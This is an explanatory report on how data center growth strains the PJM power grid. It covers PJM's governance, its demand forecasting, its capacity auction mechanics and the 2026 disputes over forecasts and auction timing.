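# How data center demand is straining the PJM power grid and raising electricity bills

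## What PJM is and what Reuters reported in July 2025

PJM Interconnection runs the largest power grid in the United States. It operates the high-voltage lines and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. This territory has about 67 million people and more data centers than any other region in the world. In July 2025, Reuters reported that data centers there were using power faster than companies could build plants to supply it. Reuters also reported that electricity bills were expected to rise by more than 20% that summer in some parts of the territory.

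The article traced the trouble to an auction held a year earlier. PJM runs auctions for capacity, a commitment to be able to supply power or cut demand when the grid is most stressed. Buyers pay for capacity separately from electricity. In the 2024 auction the price rose by more than 800%, and part of that increase was now reaching households. By the time Reuters published, Pennsylvania's governor was threatening to take the state out of PJM, PJM's chief executive had announced his departure, and its board chair and another board member had lost their seats in a vote.

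Reuters did not name the areas covered by the 20% projection or its source, so the figure is a poor guide to bills for a typical household in the region. *US electricity bills to surge amid PJM grid strain* (samatharenigunta, 2025), a trade-press summary, applied the figure to all 13 states, which Reuters had not done.

Some listings also date the article to February 2026, which is wrong. Slashdot's *America's Largest Power Grid Is Struggling To Meet Demand From AI* linked to it on 9 July 2025, and the newspaper Orissa Post carried Reuters' *AI taking toll on America's largest power grid* (2025) the next day. Reuters published a separate story about PJM on 13 February 2026, Balaraman and Saha's *PJM plan could accelerate data center power deals, analysts say* (2026). It describes a plan under which new large power users would either bring their own generation or accept cuts when supply ran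 short.

### The reasons PJM gave, and its critics' reasons

PJM mostly blamed high prices on factors outside its control. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, told Reuters that prices would stay high as long as demand grew faster than supply. PJM pointed to state energy policies that, in its view, had closed fossil-fuel plants too early, and to the growth of data centers in Northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" and other hubs. It expected demand to grow by 32 gigawatts by 2030, 30 of them from data centers. Shields added that PJM had cleared about 46 gigawatts of new power projects in recent years, but that developers had not built them because of local opposition, supply chain backups or trouble with financing.

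More than a dozen power developers, regulators, energy lawyers and other experts told Reuters that PJM had made matters worse. They said it had repeatedly delayed its auctions while regulators considered rule changes, which left developers less time to plan new plants. They also criticized its handling of the interconnection queue, the line of proposed power plants waiting for PJM to study and approve their connection. In 2022, faced with more than 2,000 requests from renewable power projects, PJM stopped processing new applications. Joshua Macey of Yale Law School said of PJM's later reforms, "It's pointless if they haven't fixed the interconnection queue." PJM maintained that the queue had not caused the shortfall.

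Nobody in the article disputed that demand had outpaced supply, but they disagreed about what had held supply back. PJM's territory had lost a net 5.6 gigawatts of generation over the previous decade, and it added about 5 gigawatts in 2024, less than the smaller grids in California and Texas. The 46 gigawatts of approved but unbuilt generation support PJM's case, since they show that approval did not guarantee construction. But they don't show whether auctions held on time and a faster queue would have produced more plants before data center demand took off.

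### What PJM does

PJM began as a power pool, in which neighboring utilities shared electricity. In 2002 it became the country's first fully functioning regional transmission organization, a non-profit body that runs the grid for many utilities and must stay independent of them all. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's guide *What is PJM and what does it do?*, utilities that join PJM still own their transmission lines but let PJM operate them. At the end of 2025, PJM had 1,116 members, and its territory had 88,417 miles of transmission lines and 185,989 megawatts of generating capacity.

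PJM's most immediate job is to keep electricity supply and demand equal at every moment. Most of the matching happens a day ahead. Power plants offer electricity for each hour of the next day, and PJM's software picks the cheapest combination that can meet expected demand. On the day, a real-time market adjusts for unexpected changes, such as a hotter afternoon or a plant breakdown, with new prices every five minutes.

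PJM can use the cheapest combination of power plants only if the transmission lines can carry the electricity. An overloaded line heats up and stretches, and in extreme cases it can touch a tree or another line and cause an outage. When a line nears its limit, PJM may therefore run an expensive plant close to a city and leave a cheaper, distant one idle. Grid operators call this congestion, and it is one reason power can cost more in one part of PJM's territory than in another at the same moment.

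PJM also plans years ahead by forecasting peak demand, running the capacity auctions, and deciding which new transmission lines the region needs. According to PJM's *Planning for the Future*, developers propose projects to meet a need, PJM's staff make a recommendation to its board, and transmission-owning utilities then obtain permits and build. PJM also studies each proposed power plant to determine what grid upgrades it would need before connecting. The plant's developer pays for the study.

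### Who decides what

PJM owns no power plants or transmission lines. It cannot order a company to build a plant, and it does not set household rates or decide whether a data center gets built. The law divides those decisions among others, and much of the dispute over bills comes from that division.

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divided authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a company that will resell the power. PJM needs FERC's approval to change its market rules. FERC does not regulate retail sales or approve the construction of power plants, though its decisions influence both. Resources for the Future's *FERC 101* explains that FERC's rulings affect wholesale prices, which can in turn affect retail prices.

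**States and local governments.** Retail rates are set by state utility commissions for privately owned utilities, by city governments for municipal utilities, and by elected or appointed boards for rural cooperatives. In many states, local governments handle siting and permits, according to NASEO, the association of state energy officials. Governors also compete for data centers. In a February 2026 letter to Illinois's governor and New Jersey's former governor, PJM (2026) sympathized with leaders who invite data centers for their economic benefits while dealing with the price increases that follow.

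Utilities own the wires, deliver the power and send the bills. Power plant owners usually decide whether to build a plant, what price to offer and when to retire it. But in May 2025 the Trump administration, citing fears of blackouts, ordered two Pennsylvania plants that were about to retire to keep running through the summer.

FERC requires every regional grid operator to provide objective monitoring of its markets, according to a PJM fact sheet (2020). An independent firm, Monitoring Analytics, monitors PJM's markets. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes the job as watching for manipulation and for companies with enough market power to raise prices, finding flaws in the rules, and recommending changes. The firm cannot impose new rules itself.

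PJM's rules usually start with its members, who include plant owners, utilities, power traders and large customers. They vote in five sectors, each worth 20% of the vote, so a sector with many members cannot outvote the rest. A proposal needs two-thirds support in each of two senior committees. The ten-member board then decides whether to file it with FERC, although members can also file certain changes themselves by a two-thirds vote. State consumer advocates vote in the sector for electricity users, but state utility commissions have no vote, even though they answer to the public for retail rates.

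Anyone who thinks an existing rule is unjust can skip this process and complain to FERC directly. Consumer advocates from Maryland, New Jersey and other states did so after the 2024 price jump and asked for a new auction.

### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and a sense of scale

A megawatt measures how fast a customer is using electricity, and a megawatt-hour measures how much the customer has used over time. A machine that draws one megawatt uses one megawatt-hour every hour, or 24 in a day. Household bills list electricity use in kilowatt-hours, and 1,000 of those make a megawatt-hour. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.

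Customers use energy, measured in megawatt-hours, all year, but the grid must also have enough capacity, measured in megawatts, to meet demand in its worst hour. PJM delivered 828,161 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average of about 94,500 megawatts, while its record peak, set in 2006, was 165,563 megawatts. Some plants therefore sit idle for most of the year but are needed on a few afternoons. On 2 July 2026, demand reached 162,713 megawatts, according to preliminary figures in *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). Including the demand that customers were paid to cut, the figure was 168,158 megawatts, a new record.

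Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Warns Extreme Heat May Trigger Supply Crunch* (2025) reports that one megawatt is typically enough for 800 homes in PJM. The Reuters comparison of 46 gigawatts to 40 million homes implies a similar number, about 870. At 800 homes per megawatt, the average home draws 1.25 kilowatts and uses roughly 900 kilowatt-hours a month.

*PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal under which PJM would treat a new customer as a "large load" if it draws at least 50 megawatts. A 50-megawatt data center running at full power around the clock would use 438,000 megawatt-hours a year, as much as 40,000 homes. That is a tiny share of PJM's total, but the 30 gigawatts of data center growth that PJM expected by 2030 equals 600 such sites, or the consumption of 24 million homes.

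### What wholesale power costs

Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for three main things when they buy wholesale power in PJM:

- Energy is the electricity itself, priced in dollars per megawatt-hour. Fuel is a large part of its cost.
- Capacity is the commitment to be available, priced in dollars per megawatt-day: the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day, whether or not anyone uses it.
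- Transmission is the cost of the high-voltage lines.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) adds these up and divides by the megawatt-hours that customers used. The results for the first seven months of 2025 and of 2026, in dollars per megawatt-hour, are:

| Part of wholesale cost | Jan–July 2025 | Jan–July 2026 | Change | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | +46.5% | 64.8% |
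| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | +138.5% | 16.6% |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | +6.3% | 16.6% |
| Reserves, other grid services and administration | $1.71 | $2.34 | +37% | 2.0% |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | +46.5% | 100% |

An 800% jump in the capacity price could coincide with a 20% rise in bills because capacity was only a tenth of wholesale cost in early 2025, and household bills also include the cost of local wires, which wholesale cost leaves out. Capacity has since become a much larger cost. It exceeded transmission costs every month from June 2025, when the higher auction price took effect, through December, which had not happened since 2019.

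Energy was still the main reason wholesale power cost more in 2026, accounting for about 65% of the $36.96 increase, while capacity accounted for about 30%. Weather caused some of the increase. The monthly average reached $191 per megawatt-hour in January, during Winter Storm Fern, and was back to about $85 by March. Higher fuel costs also contributed.

Transmission penalties were the largest single contributor to higher energy prices in the first half of 2026. When a line is over its limit and no available power plant can relieve it, PJM's rules can set the price using a penalty, by default $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics attributed 45% of the increase in real-time energy prices to these penalties. PJM often lowers a line's limit in its software, typically by 5%, which triggers the penalty before the line reaches its actual rating. Monitoring Analytics said PJM should not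 do this without much better supporting analysis. Higher energy prices are therefore not enough to show that the region is short of power plants or that data centers are to blame.

For the household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the averages in the table work out to a monthly wholesale cost of about $72 in early 2025 and $105 a year later. The capacity portion rose from about $7 to $17. These figures only give a sense of scale, because many suppliers buy power well in advance and few households pay the current wholesale price.

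### From forecast to bill

Data centers can raise other people's bills by increasing PJM's forecast of peak demand. When the forecast rises, PJM must buy more capacity at auction. If plant owners cannot offer much more, the price rises for all the capacity PJM buys, including what it needs for existing customers. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay these costs and recover them from households and businesses under state rules. In July 2025, McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the latest auction's total cost was more than $16 billion.

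## How data centers enter PJM's demand forecast

Each January, PJM publishes a forecast of electricity demand for the next 20 years. It uses a statistical model of past use to forecast demand from homes, offices and most factories, but relies on utilities to report the data center projects they expect to serve. PJM's staff then decide how much of that data center demand to count, and most of the dispute over the forecast is about that decision.

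### The base model

For the January 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) used data from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how electricity use by homes, businesses and industry responds to weather and the economy. It added economic projections from Moody's Analytics, data on appliance efficiency, and estimates of customers' solar panels and electric vehicles. It then ran 403 weather scenarios based on records from 1994 to 2024, because the annual peak depends heavily on how hot the hottest days are.

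A model like this can't predict a new data center, because one campus can add hundreds of megawatts in a county where population and employment hardly change. PJM therefore handles data centers separately. It subtracts the demand of existing data centers from the historical record, forecasts everything else, and then adds back a total for all data centers, existing and planned (Mooney, 2026, *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast*).

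The subtraction prevents double counting. In Mooney's example, data centers reach 550 megawatts in the last year of the forecast. If PJM left them in the historical record, the trend would already include 240 of those megawatts, and adding the full 550 would count the 240 twice.

### What utilities report and what PJM accepts

Each July, PJM asks utilities about large changes in demand that its model would miss. They reply in early September and present their figures to a PJM committee later that month. PJM reviews their submissions during the autumn and publishes the forecast in January. The auction scheduled for December 2026 therefore relies on information utilities sent about 15 months earlier.

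PJM calls the additions large load adjustments. It tightened its review of them for the 2026 forecast, as Mooney (2025) describes in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*:

- PJM sorts projects into firm and non-firm. A firm project has a commitment such as a service agreement or a construction contract, and only firm projects can affect the capacity auction.
- Data centers tend to use less power than they ask for, so PJM counts 70% of the request unless the utility can support another figure.
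- It assumes that a new data center takes at least three years to reach full demand.
- In most areas, it ignores non-firm projects before 2030 and counts half of their demand after that. It then reduces the total further to fit national projections of data center growth.
- It rejects requests that its economic data already cover, such as one from Duke Energy for new manufacturing.

Suppose a developer asks a utility for 1,000 megawatts from 2028. If the project is firm, PJM counts 700 megawatts, which the data center reaches in 2031 at the earliest. If it is non-firm, PJM counts nothing before 2030 and at most 350 megawatts afterwards.

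The national check matters because PJM estimated that it had about 40% of the country's data centers in 2025. It also estimated that national projections were consistent with up to about 30 gigawatts of data center growth in its territory between 2025 and 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded that. In December 2025, PJM (2025) wrote that its review had produced a "significantly lower" forecast than the utilities had submitted.

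A data center with firm status may still not open on time. For Exelon's utilities, which serve Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, PJM accepted every submitted project as firm because each had a construction commitment and a financial deposit. A deposit gives the developer a reason to finish, but the developer still needs to get local permits and transformers.

For its capacity auction, PJM converts the finished forecast into the reliability requirement, the amount of capacity needed to limit expected shortages to one day in ten years. Transmission planners look further ahead when they use the forecast to decide where the region needs new lines. The study year in the 2026 forecast was 2031, late enough to include non-firm projects. A data center without a firm commitment can therefore strengthen the case for a new line, even though it can't add to the capacity PJM buys.

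### Where the data centers are

Northern Virginia's data center cluster began in the 1990s around an early internet exchange, a place where networks connect to one another. Later data centers could use the fiber-optic cables already there, and Virginia exempted their equipment from sales tax. Companies also wanted to be close to those already there, because shorter distances make connections faster.

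In May 2026, PJM (2026) published a comparison of forecast and actual large load. Actual large load in July 2025 was 8,167 megawatts, with 68% in the Dominion zone, which includes Northern Virginia, and 21% in the American Electric Power zone, which includes central Ohio. PJM expects the growth to spread out by 2030, with Dominion's share falling to 36% and the Chicago area and PPL Electric's territory in eastern Pennsylvania each reaching about 13%.

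Because the demand is concentrated, transmission lines must carry all that power to a few places. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), which represents the state's utility customers, complained to FERC in May that such concentrated growth was driving a "massive transmission expansion".

Data centers also differ from most customers in when they use power. Demand from air conditioning peaks sharply on hot afternoons and then falls. A data center runs day and night, so it will almost certainly be using power in the hour when the grid is most stressed, unless its owner agrees to cut back.

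In its January 2026 forecast, PJM expects the new demand to be there nearly all the time. Between 2026 and 2036, annual energy use rises by 581,554 gigawatt-hours, or about 66 gigawatts averaged over every hour of the year. The summer peak also rises by about 66 gigawatts, and the winter peak by 67. Average demand goes from about 62% of the summer peak to 74%, which leaves fewer months of low demand when power plants can close for maintenance.

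### How the forecast has changed

PJM's headline growth figures are hard to compare because they measure different things over different periods.

| Date of figure | Growth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32 GW by 2030 | All demand; 30 GW from data centers |
| January 2026 | 66 GW by 2036 | Summer peak, starting from 2026 |
| July 2026 | About 70 GW by 2038 | New large loads only |

In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for summer peak demand by 2.6 gigawatts for 2026, 4.4 gigawatts for 2028 and 1.6 gigawatts for 2031. But it raised its ten-year growth forecast from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, according to Utility Dive, and expected a peak of 222 gigawatts in 2036. Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026) reported that PJM still expected demand to grow 17% by 2030.

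Data centers explain only part of the near-term cut. For summer 2026, revised estimates for large loads and electric vehicles lowered the forecast by 0.7% and 0.1%, and weaker economic projections lowered it by 0.5%, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026). Large local changes also offset each other in the modest regional totals. For 2031, PJM added 3.7 gigawatts to its forecast for the Chicago area and subtracted 3.7 gigawatts from its forecast for American Electric Power's zone.

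The 70-gigawatt figure comes from *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*, a July 2026 letter by PJM's board chair (Conboy, 2026). It extends two years beyond the ten-year growth figure in the January forecast and covers only large loads, so it is not evidence that the demand outlook had strengthened since January.

In July 2026, the utility company Exelon cut its estimate of "high probability" projects to 11 gigawatts, nearly 40% below the 18 gigawatts it had listed at the end of 2025. Other utilities also lowered their large load forecasts, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the lower forecasts could shrink PJM's planned one-time purchase of new capacity from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630.

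### How a forecast becomes inflated

A developer looking for a site may ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. Each utility sees a plausible customer and reports it to PJM, so PJM can receive two or three reports of the same data center. The Altoona Mirror calls these "ghost projects". Other developers may have a site in mind but no tenant, permit or financing. A commentary in RTO Insider, a trade publication, warned that utilities may never serve most of the current requests.

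Even a real project can inflate the forecast if its developer is too optimistic about timing. If a utility reports that a data center will open in 2029 but it opens in 2031, PJM will buy capacity for it two years early. Before the January cut, E&E News reported in *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* that PJM wanted more evidence on how quickly developers could build, given shortages of chips and other electronics.

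In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025) warned that the additions proposed for the 2026 forecast would raise capacity costs and lead to more transmission projects. If the data center industry then suffered large losses, existing customers could end up paying for equipment nobody needed.

PJM's board ordered further changes to the review in January 2026. According to *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments* (Bobbio, 2026), these include state review of utilities' requests, checks for duplicates and more use of outside experts. PJM hired the consultancy Charles River Associates for an independent review. For the 2027 forecast, PJM also asked utilities for each facility's owner and location, and whether the developer controls the site and has permits (PJM, 2026).

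In July, the board went further and announced a large load registry. Utilities would have to supply the information PJM needs to make its forecasts more accurate and transparent, and PJM would publish what confidentiality rules allow. With owners and locations in one place, PJM could spot a project that appears under two utilities. A duplicate listed under a different location or company name would be harder to catch, and PJM still couldn't tell from the registry whether a developer will find a tenant.

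### Delay or weak demand?

Jefferies' analysts argued in January that the lower near-term forecast reflected "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand". If they are right, the region still needs the power plants, only a little later. But customers could pay for capacity they don't need if many of the data centers are never built.

PJM's January forecast can't show whether non-firm projects are late or will never be built. Its new rules count none of these projects before 2030 and part of them afterwards, which lowers the forecast for the early years and preserves the later growth in either case. The R Street Institute, a think tank, concluded more narrowly in *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* that PJM's check on financial commitments was working.

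Jefferies also predicted that the next auctions would fall short of PJM's target. The first of them fell short by 6,831 megawatts, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. But PJM bases that target on its own forecast, so an inflated forecast would also produce a shortfall.

Actual electricity use is better evidence, and so far it supports Jefferies. PJM had forecast 7,735 megawatts of large load for July 2025, and actual use was 6% higher. The true gap may be wider, since several utilities with forecast load had no record of actual use. But this comparison is a weak guide to 2029, because the forecast was for only one summer ahead and most of the data centers in question were probably already running or close to opening.

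Record demand in July 2026 was about 12 gigawatts above PJM's January forecast for that summer, counting the demand that customers cut in return for payment. The gap doesn't measure data center growth, because PJM forecasts for typical weather and the record came during extreme heat.

The later utility figures suggest lost demand rather than delay. Exelon's category is based on probability, which suggests that it had come to doubt some projects altogether, though a long delay can also make a project less likely. The best test would be to track individual projects from one year's requests to the next and count how many were postponed and how many disappeared, which the registry could make possible. Until then, the evidence supports both delay and some loss of demand but doesn't show how much of each.

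### The request to delay the December auction

PJM planned to hold its auction for the 2029/2030 delivery year from 9 to 15 December 2026, weeks before the new forecast was due. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (August 2026), the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to keep the option of adjusting its demand figures if utilities reported lower numbers in September. The office cited Exelon's cut and the growing difficulty of getting local approval for data centers.

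PJM's chief executive, Mills (2026), refused. He wrote that PJM would need FERC's permission, which would create uncertainty about the auction. He also expected no savings for customers, because the auction has a temporary price cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and demand would have to fall substantially before the price dropped below it. In addition, PJM had already proposed to leave out any additional new large loads that did not bring their own capacity.

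Consumer advocates tried again on 18 November, this time asking PJM to delay the auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, also called for a delay (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). The firm had argued since February for separating data center demand from ordinary demand. Under its *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026), PJM's regular auctions would cover ordinary demand, while data centers that didn't bring new generation would buy capacity in a separate auction.

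Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026) reported the monitor's estimate that using the current forecast would cost customers an extra $5 billion to $10 billion. That is about $75 to $150 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses would pay part of it. PJM maintained that a delay would save little because of the price cap. Much of this disagreement is about how much demand PJM would remove from the forecast. A modest correction could leave the price at the cap, as Mills wrote, but removing all forecast data center demand could push it well below.

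PJM's board rejected the request on 25 November. Conboy argued that a late postponement would disrupt the market and that removing the demand would leave the region with less capacity, after two auctions that had already fallen short. Data centers left out of the forecast could still open, and every customer would then share a smaller reserve. PJM's plan to exclude new large loads addressed this by requiring them to cut their use first in a shortage. The advocates proposed to address it through the separate auction, which would buy capacity for data centers and charge the companies for it.

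Eight consumer advocate offices and other state representatives, from seven states, took the matter to FERC on 27 November. They pointed out that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year began, and that it had held earlier auctions closer to the years they covered. They also warned that FERC might be unable to undo the results after the auction. On 30 November, PJM called this a "sweeping change", too large for an emergency proceeding less than two weeks before the auction, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). As of 2 December, no FERC ruling had been reported, and the auction was still set to open on 9 December.

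## How the capacity auction turns the forecast into a price

Each capacity auction covers one delivery year, which runs from June 1 to May 31. Plant owners and other sellers offer capacity, and PJM pays the same price to every seller it selects in a given area. PJM normally holds auctions more than three years ahead, but repeated delays have shortened the lead time. It held the auction for 2028/29 in July 2026, about 23 months before that year begins.

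### The standard and the reserve margin

The one-day-in-ten-years standard behind the reliability requirement accepts a small risk of shortage, because protection against every conceivable emergency would cost far more.

To find how much capacity meets the standard, PJM's planners simulate the delivery year under many combinations of weather and plant breakdowns. They use weather records from 1993 to 2025 and plant performance records from 2012 to 2025, according to *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (Rocha-Garrido, 2026). For 2028/29, they modeled 196,871 megawatts of installed capacity and found it could serve a peak of 162,063 megawatts at the accepted level of risk.

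That capacity is about 21.5% more than the peak. The planners subtracted 1.5 percentage points for help PJM can expect from neighboring grids, which left a target reserve margin of 20%. The margin covers plant breakdowns and worse weather than the forecast assumes.

### How PJM rates power plants

Two plants with the same maximum output may not be equally useful in an emergency. PJM therefore buys accredited capacity, which is a plant's maximum output reduced to what PJM expects from it when a shortage is most likely. In PJM's model most of the risk falls in winter, when cold can interrupt gas supplies and solar panels produce little. The ratings for some common types are:

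| Type of resource | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Demand response (customers paid to cut their use) | 91% | 90% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas turbine with a second fuel | 79% | 76% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine without a second fuel | 67% | 59% |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar with panels that follow the sun | 10% | 7% |

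At the 2028/29 ratings, 100 megawatts of nuclear capacity counts as 96, and 100 megawatts of solar counts as 10. Most ratings fell for 2029/30 because even more of the modeled risk was in winter. Rocha-Garrido lists data centers among the causes because they are growing so fast that they add more demand in January than they did the summer before.

A new rating can change supply without anyone building or closing a plant. For 2027/28, PJM began requiring demand response to be available in every hour of the year and changed how it measured participating customers' winter demand. Largely as a result, the rating for demand response rose from 69% to 92%. PJM (2025) reported that it then bought 7,299 megawatts of demand response in the auction, up from 5,531, although the amount offered before the rating was applied had hardly changed.

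Because PJM buys accredited megawatts, it also has to express its requirement in them. It adds the reserve margin to the forecast peak and multiplies the result by the average accreditation of all resources. For 2028/29, the reserve margin was 20% and the average accreditation was 78.34%, so the requirement was 1.20 × 0.7834, or about 94.01%, of the forecast peak. The requirement is smaller than the peak even though it includes reserves, because an accredited megawatt usually represents more than one megawatt of actual plant.

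PJM overhauled its accreditation method for 2025/26, which makes comparisons with older capacity totals misleading. The requirement fell 12%, from 164,108 to 144,450 megawatts, even though the forecast peak rose by 3,243 megawatts, according to PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters*. The drop came from a change in how PJM counts both its needs and its plants, so the reserve margin is a better guide to how conditions changed.

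Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model behind these calculations and estimated that its errors had cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to its own version of the model, published the analysis. Only subscribers can see the method, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

### The demand curve

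PJM buys capacity in the auction on customers' behalf, using a demand curve that it draws up in advance and that FERC approves. The curve slopes downward, so PJM will pay more per megawatt when capacity is scarce than when it is plentiful.

A sloping curve softens price swings and lets PJM buy some capacity beyond the target when it is cheap. If PJM instead bought exactly the requirement at whatever price that took, a small surplus could push the price close to zero, and a small shortage could push it to the maximum.

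The height of the curve depends on what a new power plant would need to earn. PJM estimates the full cost of building and running one, and also what its owner could earn by selling energy and other grid services. According to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the curve uses the larger of two amounts:

- 115% of the new plant's cost, minus 75% of its other earnings
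- 20% of the new plant's cost

Suppose a new plant costs $600 per megawatt-day and can earn $200 from other sales. The first amount is then $540 ($690 minus $150) and the second is $120, so PJM would use the larger, $540. The second amount matters only when energy earnings are high enough to push the first below it.

PJM reviews the curve every few years. *Affidavit of Dr. Kathleen Spees, Dr. Samuel A. Newell* (Spees, Newell and Thompson, 2025) compares the current curve with the previous one. PJM first used the current curve for 2028/29, but it had little effect because of the temporary price cap and floor that PJM negotiated with the states and FERC approved.

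### Offers and the clearing price

Each seller tells PJM how much accredited capacity it has and the lowest price it will accept. An owner whose plant already makes a profit from selling energy can offer capacity very cheaply, while the owner of an old plant that needs repairs may ask for much more. PJM accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until the next one costs more than the demand curve allows. The clearing price is the price at which the offers meet the curve.

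Every selected seller gets that price, including those that asked for less. For 2028/29, the power company Constellation sold 18,875 megawatts of capacity, 15,700 of them nuclear. At $325 per megawatt-day, the total is worth about $2.24 billion for the year, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

Paying every seller the same price means that some plants receive more than they need to stay open, but it lets owners offer what they actually need and still receive the market price. If PJM paid each seller only what it asked for, owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept.

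A single price also gives a large company a reason to hold back one plant and earn more on the rest. PJM's rules therefore require most existing plants to take part. PJM also tests whether it could meet its needs without the three largest sellers. The region failed that test for 2028/29, so PJM limited the prices existing plants could ask for. Owners still left out 279 megawatts they should have offered, down from 1,004 megawatts in the previous auction, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). They cannot sell that capacity for the delivery year by other means, and PJM and the market monitor can examine why they withheld it.

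Prices can differ by area. PJM calculates how much power each area could import in an emergency, and if imports and cheap local plants are not enough, it accepts more expensive local offers. Everyone selling in that area then gets a higher price. In the 2025/26 auction, some local prices hit their caps, the highest of which was $466.35, compared with a regional price of $269.92. The latest auctions have had one price everywhere because the whole region reached the price cap. Stu Bresler, PJM's chief operating officer, acknowledged that the cap stops local prices from rising where supply is especially tight.

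### Why a small change moves the price so much

In a simplified region, owners offer 60 megawatts at $0 per megawatt per day, 30 megawatts at $50 and 20 megawatts at $200. If the region needs 88 megawatts, the price is $50 and the total cost is $4,400 a day. If it needs 92 megawatts, the price is $200 and the total cost is $18,400 a day. Demand rises by less than 5%, but the cost more than quadruples because the higher price applies to all 92 megawatts.

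PJM's sloping demand curve reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Sellers can't respond quickly, since a large power plant usually takes longer to build than the 18 to 23 months between recent auctions and their delivery years. At a higher price, an owner may keep an old plant open or a factory may sign up for demand response, but once those options run out, raising the price further adds almost no capacity.

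The 2028/29 auction came very close to that point. PJM bought all but 77 megawatts of the year-round capacity on offer. When it simulated the auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 but PJM gained only those 77 megawatts, although sellers might have made different offers without a cap.

The price jumped before there was any shortage. In the auction for 2024/25, plant owners and demand response providers offered about 8,500 megawatts more than PJM bought, and the price was $28.92. In the auction for the following year, the excess was only about 1,000 megawatts, and the price was $269.92. The region still had more capacity than its target, but its reserve margin exceeded the target by only 0.7 percentage points, down from 5.7. More than half of that drop came from PJM raising the target from 14.7% to 17.8%.

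The overhaul of accreditation took effect in the same auction, so growing demand was not the only change. In their complaint to FERC, the Joint Consumer Advocates (2024), a group of state offices that represent utility customers, argued that prices had reached record highs even though supply was adequate. Prices can rise steeply despite adequate supply when the surplus is small, but that does not settle whether the rules should have let them rise so far.

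### The 2028/29 auction step by step

The published results make it possible to follow the whole calculation:

1. PJM forecast a peak of 165,953.5 megawatts. Multiplied by 0.9401, that gave a reliability requirement of 156,013 megawatts.
2. Some utilities arrange their own capacity instead of using the auction. They supplied 10,864 megawatts, which left about 145,149 for the auction to find.
3. The auction bought 138,318 megawatts, for a total of 149,182.
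4. The region was therefore 6,831 megawatts short, or about 4.4% of the requirement.
5. The price reached the cap of $325 per megawatt-day. Multiplying 138,318 megawatts by $325 and by 365 days gives $16.4 billion.

Power Magazine gave a higher figure for the utilities' own capacity, 13,766 megawatts, but this was before accreditation. Adding it to the auction total makes the shortfall look about 2,900 megawatts smaller than it was.

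The shortfall is larger when measured in installed capacity. PJM put it at 8,716 megawatts, which left a reserve margin of 14.7% instead of 20%. At the 2028/29 ratings, filling the gap would take about 8,800 megawatts of combined-cycle gas plants or about 68,000 megawatts of solar. PJM would have thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, though blackouts won't necessarily follow.

With the price capped, buying less capacity than the target lowered the total cost. PJM estimated that meeting the target at the same price would have cost another $0.8 billion. Customers will pay auction prices on only part of the $16.4 billion, because some suppliers own plants or have separate contracts that protect them from the clearing price.

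### How much of the increase came from demand

The requirement for 2028/29 was 3,613 megawatts higher than for the previous year, mostly because the factor that converts the forecast peak into the requirement rose from 0.926 to 0.9401. This change added about 2,340 megawatts. The forecast peak rose by 1,374.5 megawatts, which added about 1,273 megawatts at the previous year's factor.

The same calculation gives quite different results for the years on either side:

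| Delivery year | Change in requirement (MW) | From forecast demand | From the conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 | +6,295 | +4,814 | +1,481 |
| 2028/29 | +3,613 | +1,273 | +2,340 |
| 2029/30 | +2,699 | +5,605 | −2,906 |

The target reserve margin stayed at 20% for 2028/29, but the factor rose because average accreditation increased from 77.20% the year before (Langbein, 2025, *27/28 BRA Results*) to 78.34%. Bresler attributed the improvement to better plant performance in recent winters and to the lower demand forecast.

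Higher ratings raised supply as well as the requirement. PJM secured about 190,000 megawatts of installed capacity, and a 1.14 percentage point increase in average accreditation added about 2,200 megawatts to its accredited value. This nearly offsets the 2,340 megawatts that the new factor added to the requirement. The change in accreditation therefore explains most of the increase in the requirement but very little of the shortfall.

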